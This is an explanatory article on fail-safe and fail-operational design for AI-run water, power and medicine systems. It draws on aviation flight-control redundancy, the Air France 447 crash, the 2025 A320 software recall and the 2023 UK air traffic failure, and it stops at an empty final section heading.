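# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for AI-controlled water, power and medicine supply

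## What the two designs are, and how an AI controller can be lost

Fail-safe and fail-operational are two ways of designing a system to handle the failure of one of its parts. A fail-safe system responds to a detected failure by moving to a state that causes no harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps delivering its essential function after the failure, because stopping would itself do harm. Railway signals are fail-safe. When the signalling equipment detects a fault, the signals turn red and the trains stop, so passengers are delayed but unhurt. An aircraft can't stop safely in flight, and its controls must keep working until it lands. Airliners therefore carry several flight-control computers, although one could do the job.

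Water treatment, electricity grids and medicine supply fall between the train and the aircraft, because a pump can stop without hurting anyone but a city cannot go without water for long. Operators run these services through operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In a conventional installation, an engineer specifies in advance how the controller holds each set point, which is the target value for something like pressure or chlorine dose. An AI controller learns this from data instead. In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) examined proposals for AI controllers in microgrids, small electricity networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. They point out that nobody specifies in advance how such a controller turns inputs into outputs, and that with some methods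 this is hard to work out even afterwards. Most of these controllers were still research projects at the time. Engineering methods for handling controller failure are much older than AI controllers, and most of them still apply.

### Safe states

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on real-time systems, based the distinction between the two designs on the physical system being controlled rather than the computer. In his scheme, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues report in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), a system is fail-safe if it can detect a failure, identify a safe state and reach it quickly. A fail-operational system must provide at least a minimal level of service even after a failure. A train can reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft in mid-air can't, however well its computer is programmed.

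Safe states differ between systems. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists some typical ones (Lundteigen, 2026). An oil or gas facility shuts down. A ship drops anchor or sails to the nearest port on reduced power, and a nuclear power station keeps its cooling water running. Some chemical plants must keep running until a particular reaction is complete, because stopping early could let it run out of control. Getting to the safe state can also be dangerous. An airbag's safe state is to fire, but if it fires without a crash, it can make the driver lose control of the car.

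Where stopping is safe, engineers usually design the system so that losing power stops it. An electrical signal holds a shutdown valve open against a spring. If the signal disappears, on command or because a wire has broken, the spring closes the valve. Foreseeable faults therefore have the same effect as a command to stop. The drawback is that a failed power supply also halts the plant when there is no other reason to stop. In a Norwegian railway signalling system that Lundteigen describes, two controllers must both actively power the relays that feed the green lamp, and if either one drops its signal, the lamp goes out. But the red lamp also needs electricity, so the designer must keep its circuit powered, according to worked answers to an NTNU exercise.

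Degraded operation is continued service at lower quality, volume or efficiency after a failure. It lies between full service and a stop, and authors disagree about how to classify it. Stolte and colleagues found that many papers on automated vehicles used all these terms without defining them, and proposed a stricter scheme. They give each combination of faults *f* a score *o(f)*: 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer doing its job, and −1 if it is unsafe. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if its available performance is at least the nominal performance of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded if it is lower. Kopetz's "minimal level of service" is looser and would count both as fail-operational. The looser sense is more useful for a utility, because a waterworks that loses its controller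 but still delivers safe water at reduced pressure has kept its essential function.

Under the stricter scheme, a label such as "fail-safe" applies to a system together with a particular combination of faults, and a single combination that the designers did not cover voids the label for the whole system. This part of the scheme is worth keeping whatever terms are used, because the claim that a plant is fail-safe is incomplete unless it specifies which faults the plant is safe against.

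Stopping a component is also different from stopping a service. Stolte and colleagues describe a car whose steering has no mechanical link to the wheel and relies on two electric motors. Motor A develops a fault and its own protection stops it from exerting any torque, so it has failed safe. If motor B can supply the full steering range alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but still adequate for safe driving, the steering is degraded. Without motor B, the driver would be unable to steer, even though motor A had failed safe. A supplier can therefore sell a water company a fail-safe AI controller and leave the town with a fail-unsafe water supply, which can only be discovered by examining the system around the controller.

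### The grace-time test

Whether a service may stop comes down to time. Grace time is the time between loss of control, or of the service, and serious harm. Stopping is an acceptable default only if

grace time > time to detect the failure + time to restore control or hand it over.

Handover is the transfer of control from the AI to a fallback controller, which is the simpler automation or the people that take over when the AI controller is lost. Car engineers use a measure similar to grace time, called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) defines it as the time span after which a failure becomes critical and by the end of which the vehicle must be in a safe state.

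Suppose a town draws its water from a tank that holds six hours' supply, and an AI controller runs the pumps that fill it. The controller crashes when the tank is full and the pumps are off. An alarm sounds after one minute, and a technician needs two hours to drive out and start the pumps by hand. The water will last well beyond that, so stopping is a reasonable default for this failure. If the tank had been a quarter full, the water would have lasted only an hour and a half, and the same default would have left the town without any. This grace time depends on the state of the plant when the controller fails, so a cautious operator calculates it for unfavorable conditions.

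The tank also shows that a safe state may last only for a limited time. If the pumps are off at noon, the waterworks is safe then but in trouble by six. A safe state is a condition in which operators can leave the process without causing harm *for a stated length of time*. Without that length, calling a state safe is close to meaningless. Energy left inside the equipment can shorten the time. A reactor, for example, still needs cooling water after it shuts down. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the superconducting magnets store so much energy that switching off the supply does not by itself make them safe; the protection systems still have to extract the energy in a controlled way. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues from this case that designers have to check the transition between states as well as the states themselves.

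In some services, one event follows another so quickly that people have little opportunity to intervene. Gazos and colleagues call this tight coupling, a term they borrow from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose prime example was the power grid. They think AI might loosen the coupling somewhat, since a controller that adapts to changing conditions can absorb disturbances that would have tripped a rigid one. That would help while the AI was working, but not when it stopped and people had to take over.

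The right-hand side of the test is easy to underestimate. Several of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something external, such as a manual reset, releases it, so the time to restore control may have to include a site visit. The fallback controller may also be broken. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates dangerous failures into those found by continuous diagnostics, those found by periodic tests, and those found only when the equipment is needed in a real emergency. All three kinds can accumulate in a fallback controller that stands idle for two years.

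### Voting among channels

When engineers cannot rely on a single controller, they install several, called channels, and combine the outputs by voting. In the usual notation for shutdown systems, *k*-out-of-*n* means that the plant stops when at least *k* of its *n* channels signal a stop. Under one-out-of-two voting, the system seldom misses a real emergency because both channels would have to fail together, but a false alarm from either one halts production. Two-out-of-two voting stops the plant only if both channels signal a stop. This prevents a shutdown from a single false alarm, but also prevents a necessary one if either channel fails to detect a real emergency. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one fault of either kind.

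Suppose each channel has a probability of 0.001, in a given hour, of failing to signal a stop that the plant needs, and the same probability of signalling one that it does not need. If the channels fail independently, the first two columns of figures below show the chances per million.

| Voting | Missed stops, independent channels | Needless stops, independent channels | Missed stops, 1% of failures common-cause |
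|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 | 1,999 | 11 |
| Two-out-of-two | 1,999 | 1 | 1,989 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 | 3 | 13 |

A two-out-of-three system fails if exactly two channels fail or all three do, which has the probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* = 0.001, that is almost exactly 3*p*², or 3 in a million. The factor of three comes from the three possible pairs of channels. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* accordingly treats the arrangement as three one-out-of-two systems for safety and three two-out-of-two systems for avoiding needless stops. The probability is the same for a controller that has to keep running and whose channels vote on every command, because it loses control when at least two of the three are wrong or dead.

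A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a flooded basement, a shared power supply or a mistake in software that all the channels run. The standard way to include it is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures disables all channels together. Teaching notes from NTNU represent the common cause as an extra, imaginary component in series with the redundant ones, so its failure disables the whole system. If β is 1% and each channel has a 0.001 probability of failure, this component contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, while independent failures add about 3 in a million. The common cause therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the risk, and adding a fourth or fifth channel would hardly reduce the common-cause contribution.

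One per cent is optimistic. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method for nuclear plant control systems in which the worst marks in every category give a β of 0.3. At that value, common causes alone produce 300 failures in a million, and three channels still fail about a third as often as one.

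Three copies of one AI model may do worse still. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), also on nuclear control, notes that common causes strike identical or similar components doing the same job in comparable conditions, and the copies fit that description exactly. If an unusual combination of sensor readings leads one copy to a bad decision, the others have the same learned parameters and the same readings, so they will probably make the same decision and the vote will be unanimous. If β is 0.9, for illustration, the probability that the three copies fail together is about 900 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy to fail. Copying protects against a dead server or a severed cable if the copies run in separate places on separate power supplies, but it gives little protection against errors of judgement.

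The remedy is diversity, meaning channels that work differently. According to the same nuclear study, diversity reduces common-cause failures but never removes them entirely, and it is also expensive. Lundteigen recalls that Norwegian railway signalling once required independent teams to write separate programs from one shared specification; a more common practice now is to run the same program on both controllers with the outputs inverted on one. Inversion can expose an electrical fault that pushes both outputs the same way, but not a wrong rule in the program. For an AI controller, the cheapest truly different channel is often a conventional one with fixed limits and a few simple rules. The design then depends on when that channel should take over.

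### Three ways to lose an AI controller

An AI controller can stop sending commands because its program crashes, the network link drops or the data centre that hosts the model loses power. Engineers have long used watchdogs to detect this. A watchdog is a separate timer that raises an alarm or forces the plant into its safe state when a regular signal from the controller is late. It can be set to detect the loss within seconds, and it also catches a controller that has become too slow to be useful.

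The controller can also act wrongly while appearing healthy. If the level gauge in the town with the six-hour tank sticks at "full", the AI leaves the pumps off. It keeps sending its regular signal, so the watchdog isn't triggered, and nobody suspects a problem until customers complain of low pressure in the fifth hour. The technician still needs two hours, which brings the total to seven, more than the tank's six. The plant therefore fails the grace-time test for a plausible mistake, even though it passed for a crash.

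Conventional equipment has this problem as well. A pressure sensor can fail by sending a value outside its permitted range, which makes the fault detectable, or by reading somewhat too low, which does not. Lundteigen (2026) lists both failures in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect, and Lundteigen puts it at 80 to 99% for the controllers in safety systems and 70 to 90% for their sensors. Those figures describe equipment whose correct output an engineer can specify in advance. An AI controller that chooses its own way of running a plant may issue a strange command that is either a mistake or an improvement, and a self-test has no list of right answers to check it against. Detection then has to come from outside the AI, through an independent measurement, hard limits on what the controller may command, or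 an operator who knows the plant. *Dependable architectures* (2017), a set of lecture slides, warns that even plausibility checks miss results that are "wrong, but plausible".

A component that goes silent is much easier to handle than one that gives wrong outputs, so designers try to build fail-silent components, which deliver either a correct output or nothing. They often do this by running two processors side by side and cutting the output when the two disagree. In lecture slides, Kopetz (2004) gives the number of units a system needs to survive *k* faults: *k* + 1 if faulty units only fall silent, 2*k* + 1 if they can fail in worse ways but remain synchronised, and 3*k* + 1 with no assumption about how they fail. Surviving a single fault therefore takes two, three or four units respectively. Two copies of one AI model make a poor fail-silent pair, because comparing their outputs reveals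 nothing when both make the same mistake. Even when a controller does go silent, the plant stays safe only if it can do without a controller for a while.

Finally, an AI controller can be lost through withdrawal, when its supplier, its operator, a court or a government removes it while it still works. If the supplier cuts off the service without notice, the timeout detects the loss as quickly as it would a crash. But it cannot distinguish between the two, and automatic restarts will keep failing for as long as the ban or dispute lasts. Repairs cannot shorten that time, which has no upper limit, so passing the grace-time test depends entirely on the handover and on how long the fallback controller can then carry the load. Redundant copies do not help, because cancelling the licence removes all of them at once, which is a common-cause failure with β equal to 1. An operator with ninety days'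 notice does not need to detect the loss and can schedule the handover for when demand is low and the tank is full. A supplier may also replace one version of a model with another behind the same connection. Replies then keep arriving on time, so the timeout does not detect that the operator has lost the controller the engineers tested.

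## Aircraft flight controls that must keep working

An airliner in cruise cannot quickly reach a safe state. The nearest runway may be an hour away, and until the aircraft gets there, its flight controls must keep moving the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail that steer it. On many modern airliners, computers turn the commands of the pilot or autopilot into electrical signals for the actuators that move these surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) states that safety-critical systems of this kind need a correct command every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Nobody could notice a failure and take over in that time, so another computer has to do it. The software in these computers is conventional, and no AI was in control on any of the flights described below.

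Other equipment on the same aircraft can fail safe. Lala and Harper give the example of engine controllers, which typically have two computers. If one fails, the engine shuts down and the aircraft flies on with its other engines. Automatic landing in fog switches from fail-safe to fail-operational during the descent. At 100 feet, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away if the landing system can no longer survive a fault. Otherwise the landing continues, and the system must keep working through any failure until touchdown. The critical part of the procedure lasts about 15 seconds.

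### One failure in a billion hours

American and European rules require manufacturers to show that any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences is "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, gives the required probability as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. At that rate, nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to one in ten million flight hours for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

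The rules for flight controls also require that no single failure have catastrophic consequences, however rare it is. With narrow exceptions, the same applies to a single failure combined with an existing hidden fault. These requirements give some protection if the probability calculation is wrong, for instance because it treated failures with a common cause as independent.

No manufacturer can demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure by flying. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion hours without a failure. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. That many hours without a failure would only show that the rate was below about 7.5 in 100 million, which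 is 75 times the permitted figure. Lala and Harper therefore rule out lifetime testing as a way to certify such systems. Certification has to rest mainly on analytical models, simulations and proofs, supported by test data.

### Nine processors in the Boeing 777

When the pilot of a Boeing 777 moves the control column, four electronic units measure the movement and send the measurements to three primary flight computers. The computers calculate how far each control surface should move and send the results back to the four units, which drive the actuators (Bartley, *Boeing B-777*, 2001).

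Each of the three primary flight computers contains three processors, known as lanes, so nine lanes do the same calculation at once. Inside each computer, the lanes check one another, and if one produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed. The three computers then compare their commands, and each passes on the middle value. For example, if they calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, all three send 2.1. The computers also use the middle reading from the three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two then disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings.

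An airline doesn't have to ground a 777 for every fault. Flight International reported that a computer runs normally on two lanes and shuts down if it loses another, and that the aircraft may fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out. Bartley gives a limit of ten days with two lanes out in different computers, and one day with a whole computer out. The flight controls keep all their functions in each of these cases, but the limits are there because the aircraft has less redundancy left. A utility could set similar limits for running a plant while its fallback controller is out of order.

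Nine copies of one processor would share its flaws and could all fail together. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, regard such common-cause failures as the dominant threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of physical hardware faults. One remedy is to use different designs, which they call dissimilar redundancy. Bartley calls the 777's lanes identical, but Flight International describes the microprocessors in each computer as different. Lala and Harper name the three types chosen during development, from Motorola, Intel and AMD. The designers originally planned to use twelve processors and three programming languages. They cut this to nine processors and one language, but were still considering three different compilers, the programs that translate the code for each chip. But all nine lanes calculate the same control rules, so voting among them would not catch a mistake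 in the rules.

If too many parts fail for normal operation, the 777 drops to a secondary mode, in which the primary computers keep working but use simpler calculations. The pilots lose the autopilot and the protections that discourage them from stalling, overspeeding or banking too steeply. Losing all airspeed and altitude data is enough to trigger secondary mode. Bartley writes that the aircraft can fly for a long time in this mode, but an airline is not allowed to send it out in that condition. In direct mode, the four electronic units bypass the primary computers and pass the pilot's control movements straight to the actuators. The aircraft enters direct mode by itself if all three computers fail. The pilots can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel, which lets them cut out primary computers that are still running but that they no longer trust.

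### Airbus computers that cut themselves off

Airbus built its flight control system from fail-silent computers. In each, a command half performs the computer's task and a monitoring half, running different software, checks it. If their results differ significantly, relays cut the computer off and a standby takes over almost instantly. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, the nose-up and nose-down movement, and any one of them is enough. The standby computers stay powered so that dormant faults show up before the computers are needed. This is one way to address the problem of a fallback controller that has stood idle for two years.

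The computers also come in two types. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), plus two others for further functions, according to *Flight Control Laws* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. Yeh (2016) writes in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* that different manufacturers made the two types, using Motorola processors in the ELACs and Intel processors in the SECs. The SECs also run simpler software with fewer functions, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust for that reason.

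Two incidents support the extra effort. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose and both ELACs stopped working. A batch of ELACs contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. More computers of the failed type would probably not have helped in either case, and Traverse and colleagues credit the dissimilar computers with keeping the controls available both times.

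As computers or sensors fail, an Airbus steps down through a series of control laws, the rules that connect the pilot's sidestick to the control surfaces. Normal law includes hard limits on angle of attack and load factor. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Load factor measures how hard a manoeuvre presses people into their seats and strains the structure. SKYbrary gives the steps below for the A330.

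| Control law | Typical trigger | What remains | What the aircraft loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Limits on angle of attack, speed, bank, pitch and load factor | Nothing |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one air-data unit or one elevator | Limits on bank and load factor; a spoken stall warning | Limit on pitch; automatic stall protection; sometimes the autopilot |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data units, or both engines out | Limit on load factor | Limit on bank as well; in some cases, high-speed and angle-of-attack protection |
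| Direct | Loss of all three primary computers or all three inertial units | Control surfaces that follow the stick directly | All protections, the autopilot and automatic trim |
| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Pitch through the trim system and direction through the rudder pedals | All computer control |

Flight controls are designed to lose comfort and protection functions early and the ability to steer last. The mechanical backup is meant only to hold the aircraft level while the pilots restart the computers. According to Yeh, the A350 instead has an electrical backup that is entirely separate from the main system, with its own generator and control unit. A treatment plant could follow a similar order, giving up energy savings first, then automatic optimisation of the chlorine dose, and the flow of safe water last.

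### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed measurements became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed. According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the faulty measurements caused the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to change to alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. "Inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path. The aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. It fell from cruising altitude to the ocean in under four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), and all 228 people on board died.

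The automatic part of the fallback worked as designed. An autopilot that relies on airspeed shouldn't keep flying without a reliable airspeed reading, and protections that act on false readings can themselves be dangerous. Alternate law left the pilots with an aircraft they could control, but without the normal-law protection that keeps the wing below its stalling angle even when a pilot holds the stick fully back. That movement could now stall the aircraft, and the pilots had to recognise this while their instruments gave conflicting readings.

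In the grace-time test, handover therefore lasts from the moment the autopilot disconnects until the people who take over understand the situation and are controlling it correctly. On Air France 447, that never happened. Four and a half minutes would have been ample for a standby computer, but it was not enough for a crew who had to work out what had failed while the aircraft was falling.

The same sensor fault disabled the automation and misled the people who took over from it, so it was a common cause of both problems. A waterworks has the same weakness if its operators must rely on the gauge that gave the AI a false reading, so they need a separate instrument, even a crude one.

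### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The A320 lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account on the search site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, says the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably began as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other, according to the notice, which would make the handover between the two redundant computers the weak point.

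Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that redundancy normally protects against this, because a particle disturbs only one channel and the others outvote it. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of every critical value. Daniels, who helped write the international standard for airborne software, suspects that the latest ELAC version, L104, contained a new function that the other channel did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. The Safety Board published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. The Board's published account describes the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor and says the investigation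 is ongoing.

Regulators acted before they had proof. Airbus had warned that, in the worst case, an elevator could move violently enough to exceed what the aircraft's structure could bear. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's emergency directive, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, required airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous software version, L103+. The alert covered about 6,000 aircraft, and fewer than 100 still needed work by 1 December, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*. The disruption was modest for a recall of this size, though Colombia's Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December.

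The controller was withdrawn while it was still working on nearly every aircraft that had it. The withdrawal went smoothly for reasons that a utility can't count on. The previous version had already flown in service, airlines could still get it, and they knew it fitted the hardware. The aircraft could also wait for it at the gate. An airliner has no safe state in the air, but it has a very good one when parked, and the directive relied on that. A city's waterworks has no equivalent safe state, so its replacement controller has to be on site before the withdrawal order arrives.

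When airlines went back to the old version, they got rid of the flaw in L104 but also lost the protection it was meant to add. A safety engineers' mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, links to a FlightGlobal article that describes L104 as an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight.

### What certification would ask of a learned controller

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. Flight controls are at level A. Traverse and colleagues describe what this involves at Airbus. Engineers write an exact specification in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition, and a tool turns much of it into code. The program runs its calculations in a fixed order at fixed intervals. When the specification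 changes, engineers rerun recorded scenarios and compare the results with those of the previous version to find unintended changes.

A learned controller would have trouble at each of these steps. Nobody writes its rules in advance, so a reviewer has nothing comparable to check line by line. Comparing it with the previous version is also less informative, because retraining can shift outputs slightly across thousands of scenarios, and an engineer has to decide which shifts matter. Flight hours cannot solve these problems, because a learned controller would need the three billion hours as much as any other, and a retrained version would arguably have to start the count again.

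Pascal Traverse, who worked on the A320's fly-by-wire system, tentatively suggested levels for three uses of AI in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026 for a meeting of dependability researchers. The slides list level C for an AI adviser that handles air traffic messages and searches documents. They list level B for a virtual co-pilot that would land the aircraft if the crew were incapacitated, and for an AI that would devise a way out of an exceptional emergency. Each level has a question mark beside it, and none is level A.

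The more powerful roles are also used less often, which lowers the risk. Suppose a crew needs the virtual co-pilot once in 100,000 flight hours and it fails one time in a hundred. It would then fail in use once in ten million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous event. An AI that flew the aircraft continuously would not have this advantage. Neither would one that set a town's chlorine dose all day, unless something simpler could catch its mistakes before they affected the water.

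Traverse and colleagues point out that the rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate its own design errors, but that a manufacturer who builds in such tolerance can reduce the effort of proving the design correct. In a design like Airbus's, a learned controller could replace the command half, with a conventional monitor able to cut it off and a conventional standby ready to take over. The monitor and the standby would need the strictest assurance. This arrangement works only if engineers can state in advance which commands are unacceptable. A safe range is fairly easy to write down for a chlorine dose, but harder for an aircraft's elevator, because its acceptable movement depends on speed, altitude and what the aircraft is doing at the time.

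### What the aviation model costs

The most visible expense is duplicated hardware. The A320 carries seven flight-control computers, though one can fly the aircraft in direct law. On the A340-600, three of the four pitch computers would satisfy the safety requirements, and Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could take off with one broken. Dissimilarity adds design work, and it has become harder to achieve because there are fewer suppliers of electronic components. Two teams choosing independently are increasingly likely to pick some of the same parts, so Airbus now has its teams agree to choose different ones. A water company that buys its AI and its fallback controller from two vendors should check for the same problem, since both products may depend on the same chip or cloud provider.

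Airbus tests its flight controls with software simulators, partial test benches and an "iron bird", a rig containing all the flight-control equipment, installed and powered as on the aircraft. Up to four aircraft then make test flights while instruments record more than 10,000 flight-control parameters. Few utilities could afford anything similar for a single plant, but several plants with the same controller could share a simulator.

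Pilots need training for as long as the aircraft flies. SKYbrary states that they must be able to control the aircraft with any or all of the protections out of action, so they have to practise for conditions that most of them will rarely meet. Boeing reduced part of this training burden through the design of the 777, which keeps the conventional column, wheel and pedals. Its computers also imitate the feel of a mechanically controlled aircraft, so pilots coming from older Boeing jets find the handling familiar. The designers of an AI-run plant could similarly keep its manual controls close to those operators already know, but the operators would still need regular practice in running the plant without the AI.

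## The 2023 British air traffic failure: a backup that stopped too

Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground until there is room for them, an option that pilots in flight lack. NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control over the United Kingdom, had to do this on 28 August 2023, when its flight-plan processing system and the backup both stopped. The software was conventional, with no AI involved. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that more than 700,000 passengers had flights delayed or cancelled.

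### One flight plan and two places called DVL

Before flying through controlled airspace, an airline files a flight plan with the aircraft's type, speed and route, which is largely a list of named points called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds further waypoints and sends the plan to the countries concerned. At NATS's control centre in Swanwick, a system called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route and passes it to the computer that supplies the controllers' screens. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018.

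At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with international rules, but its route passed two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, which are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The message contained the airline's filed route, which included only Devil's Lake, and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints, which included both.

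FPRSA-R used the longer list to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace, then looked for those points in the filed route. Airlines don't have to file the exit point, so if it was missing, the software looked for the next waypoint on the longer list, and then the one after that.

| Waypoint on the longer list | Position | In the filed route? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Entry to British airspace | Yes | Accepted as the entry point |
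| SITET | Exit from British airspace | No | Software tried the next waypoint |
| ETRAT | Just beyond the exit | No | Software tried the next waypoint |
| DVL (Deauville) | Further into France | Only as Devil's Lake | Devil's Lake accepted as the exit point |

According to this result, the aircraft would leave British airspace over North Dakota, hours before entering it, so the software could not extract a route.

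Duplicate codes are common, and the CAA panel estimated that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share one. In its final report, NATS listed six conditions that all had to hold for the failure to happen. For example, the two duplicates had to lie on opposite sides of British airspace, and the airline's flight plan had to include the first but not the second. The same flight had operated before without trouble because its route varied from day to day. NATS had described how to handle duplicates in a design document, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the rule out when it wrote the software.

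### Why both systems stopped

FPRSA-R responded by disconnecting itself from the controllers' computer and raising an alarm. In a preliminary report a week after the failure, NATS (2023) explained that safety-critical software should call for manual intervention when it cannot proceed safely. FPRSA-R was designed to fail safe because a wrong route on the screen could be dangerous. Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and to predict which ones might come too close to each other.

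The backup took over immediately. It was in a different equipment room, with its own power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It received the same plan, reached the same impossible result and stopped too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The backup's separate room and power supply could not protect it from a mistake in the program it shared with the primary system. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the CAA panel that the backup was mainly there to cover hardware failures. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept a plan that had just stopped the primary system from reaching the backup. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It had not done so for flight plans because of the cost of developing, integrating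 and checking a second program, and neither company knew of an air traffic provider that had.

### Four hours of stored plans

The controllers' computer always holds the flight plans for the next four hours, which gave NATS a nominal grace time of the same length. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and staff now had to enter every change by hand. They had seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 for FPRSA-R in a busy period. Incoming plans arrived on a single printer, in a format staff had to translate before typing them in.

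NATS told the CAA panel that it would need to restrict traffic after about two hours, however many hours of plans it had stored. But according to NATS's own investigation, some staff on the day expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours, and the team that manages traffic flow was told in one checklist to expect an outage of up to an hour.

| Time | Hours since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
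| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | The on-site engineer tries to restart the software |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | NATS asks an on-call specialist to come to Swanwick |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | 3:58 | The limit drops to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored plans run out |
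| 12:39 | 4:07 | NATS contacts the supplier |
| 13:00 | 4:28 | The limit drops to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The limits applied only to aircraft still on the ground at European airports. Most eastbound transatlantic flights were already in the air, and controllers had to handle them whatever the state of the data. Staff therefore prioritized updating the plans of airborne flights, which left less capacity for new departures.

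The service failed the grace-time test because restoring it took almost six hours. Engineers knew at once that FPRSA-R had stopped, but they took more than four hours to find out how to get it running again. The message switch that feeds FPRSA-R keeps each plan until FPRSA-R confirms that it has finished with it. FPRSA-R had stopped before confirming this one, so the switch resent it each time the two systems reconnected, and FPRSA-R stopped again. Staff had set up a queue to hold back new messages and believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R.

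Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems, found a solution within about half an hour. Its engineers had the waiting messages moved to a separate queue, which isolated the bad plan, although nobody yet knew what was wrong with it. A login problem then contributed to a further 26-minute delay. The specialist typed the correct password, but the server that engineers had started first did not contain the password database.

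NATS's procedures called for engineers to try each level of support in turn before contacting the supplier, and no single person was in charge of the whole response. The specialist's drive to Swanwick took over an hour and a half, but restrictions would probably have been needed even without it. NATS calculated that the supplier would still probably not have found a solution until 11:23, and NATS had to announce restrictions by 10:45.

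### What stopping protected and what it cost

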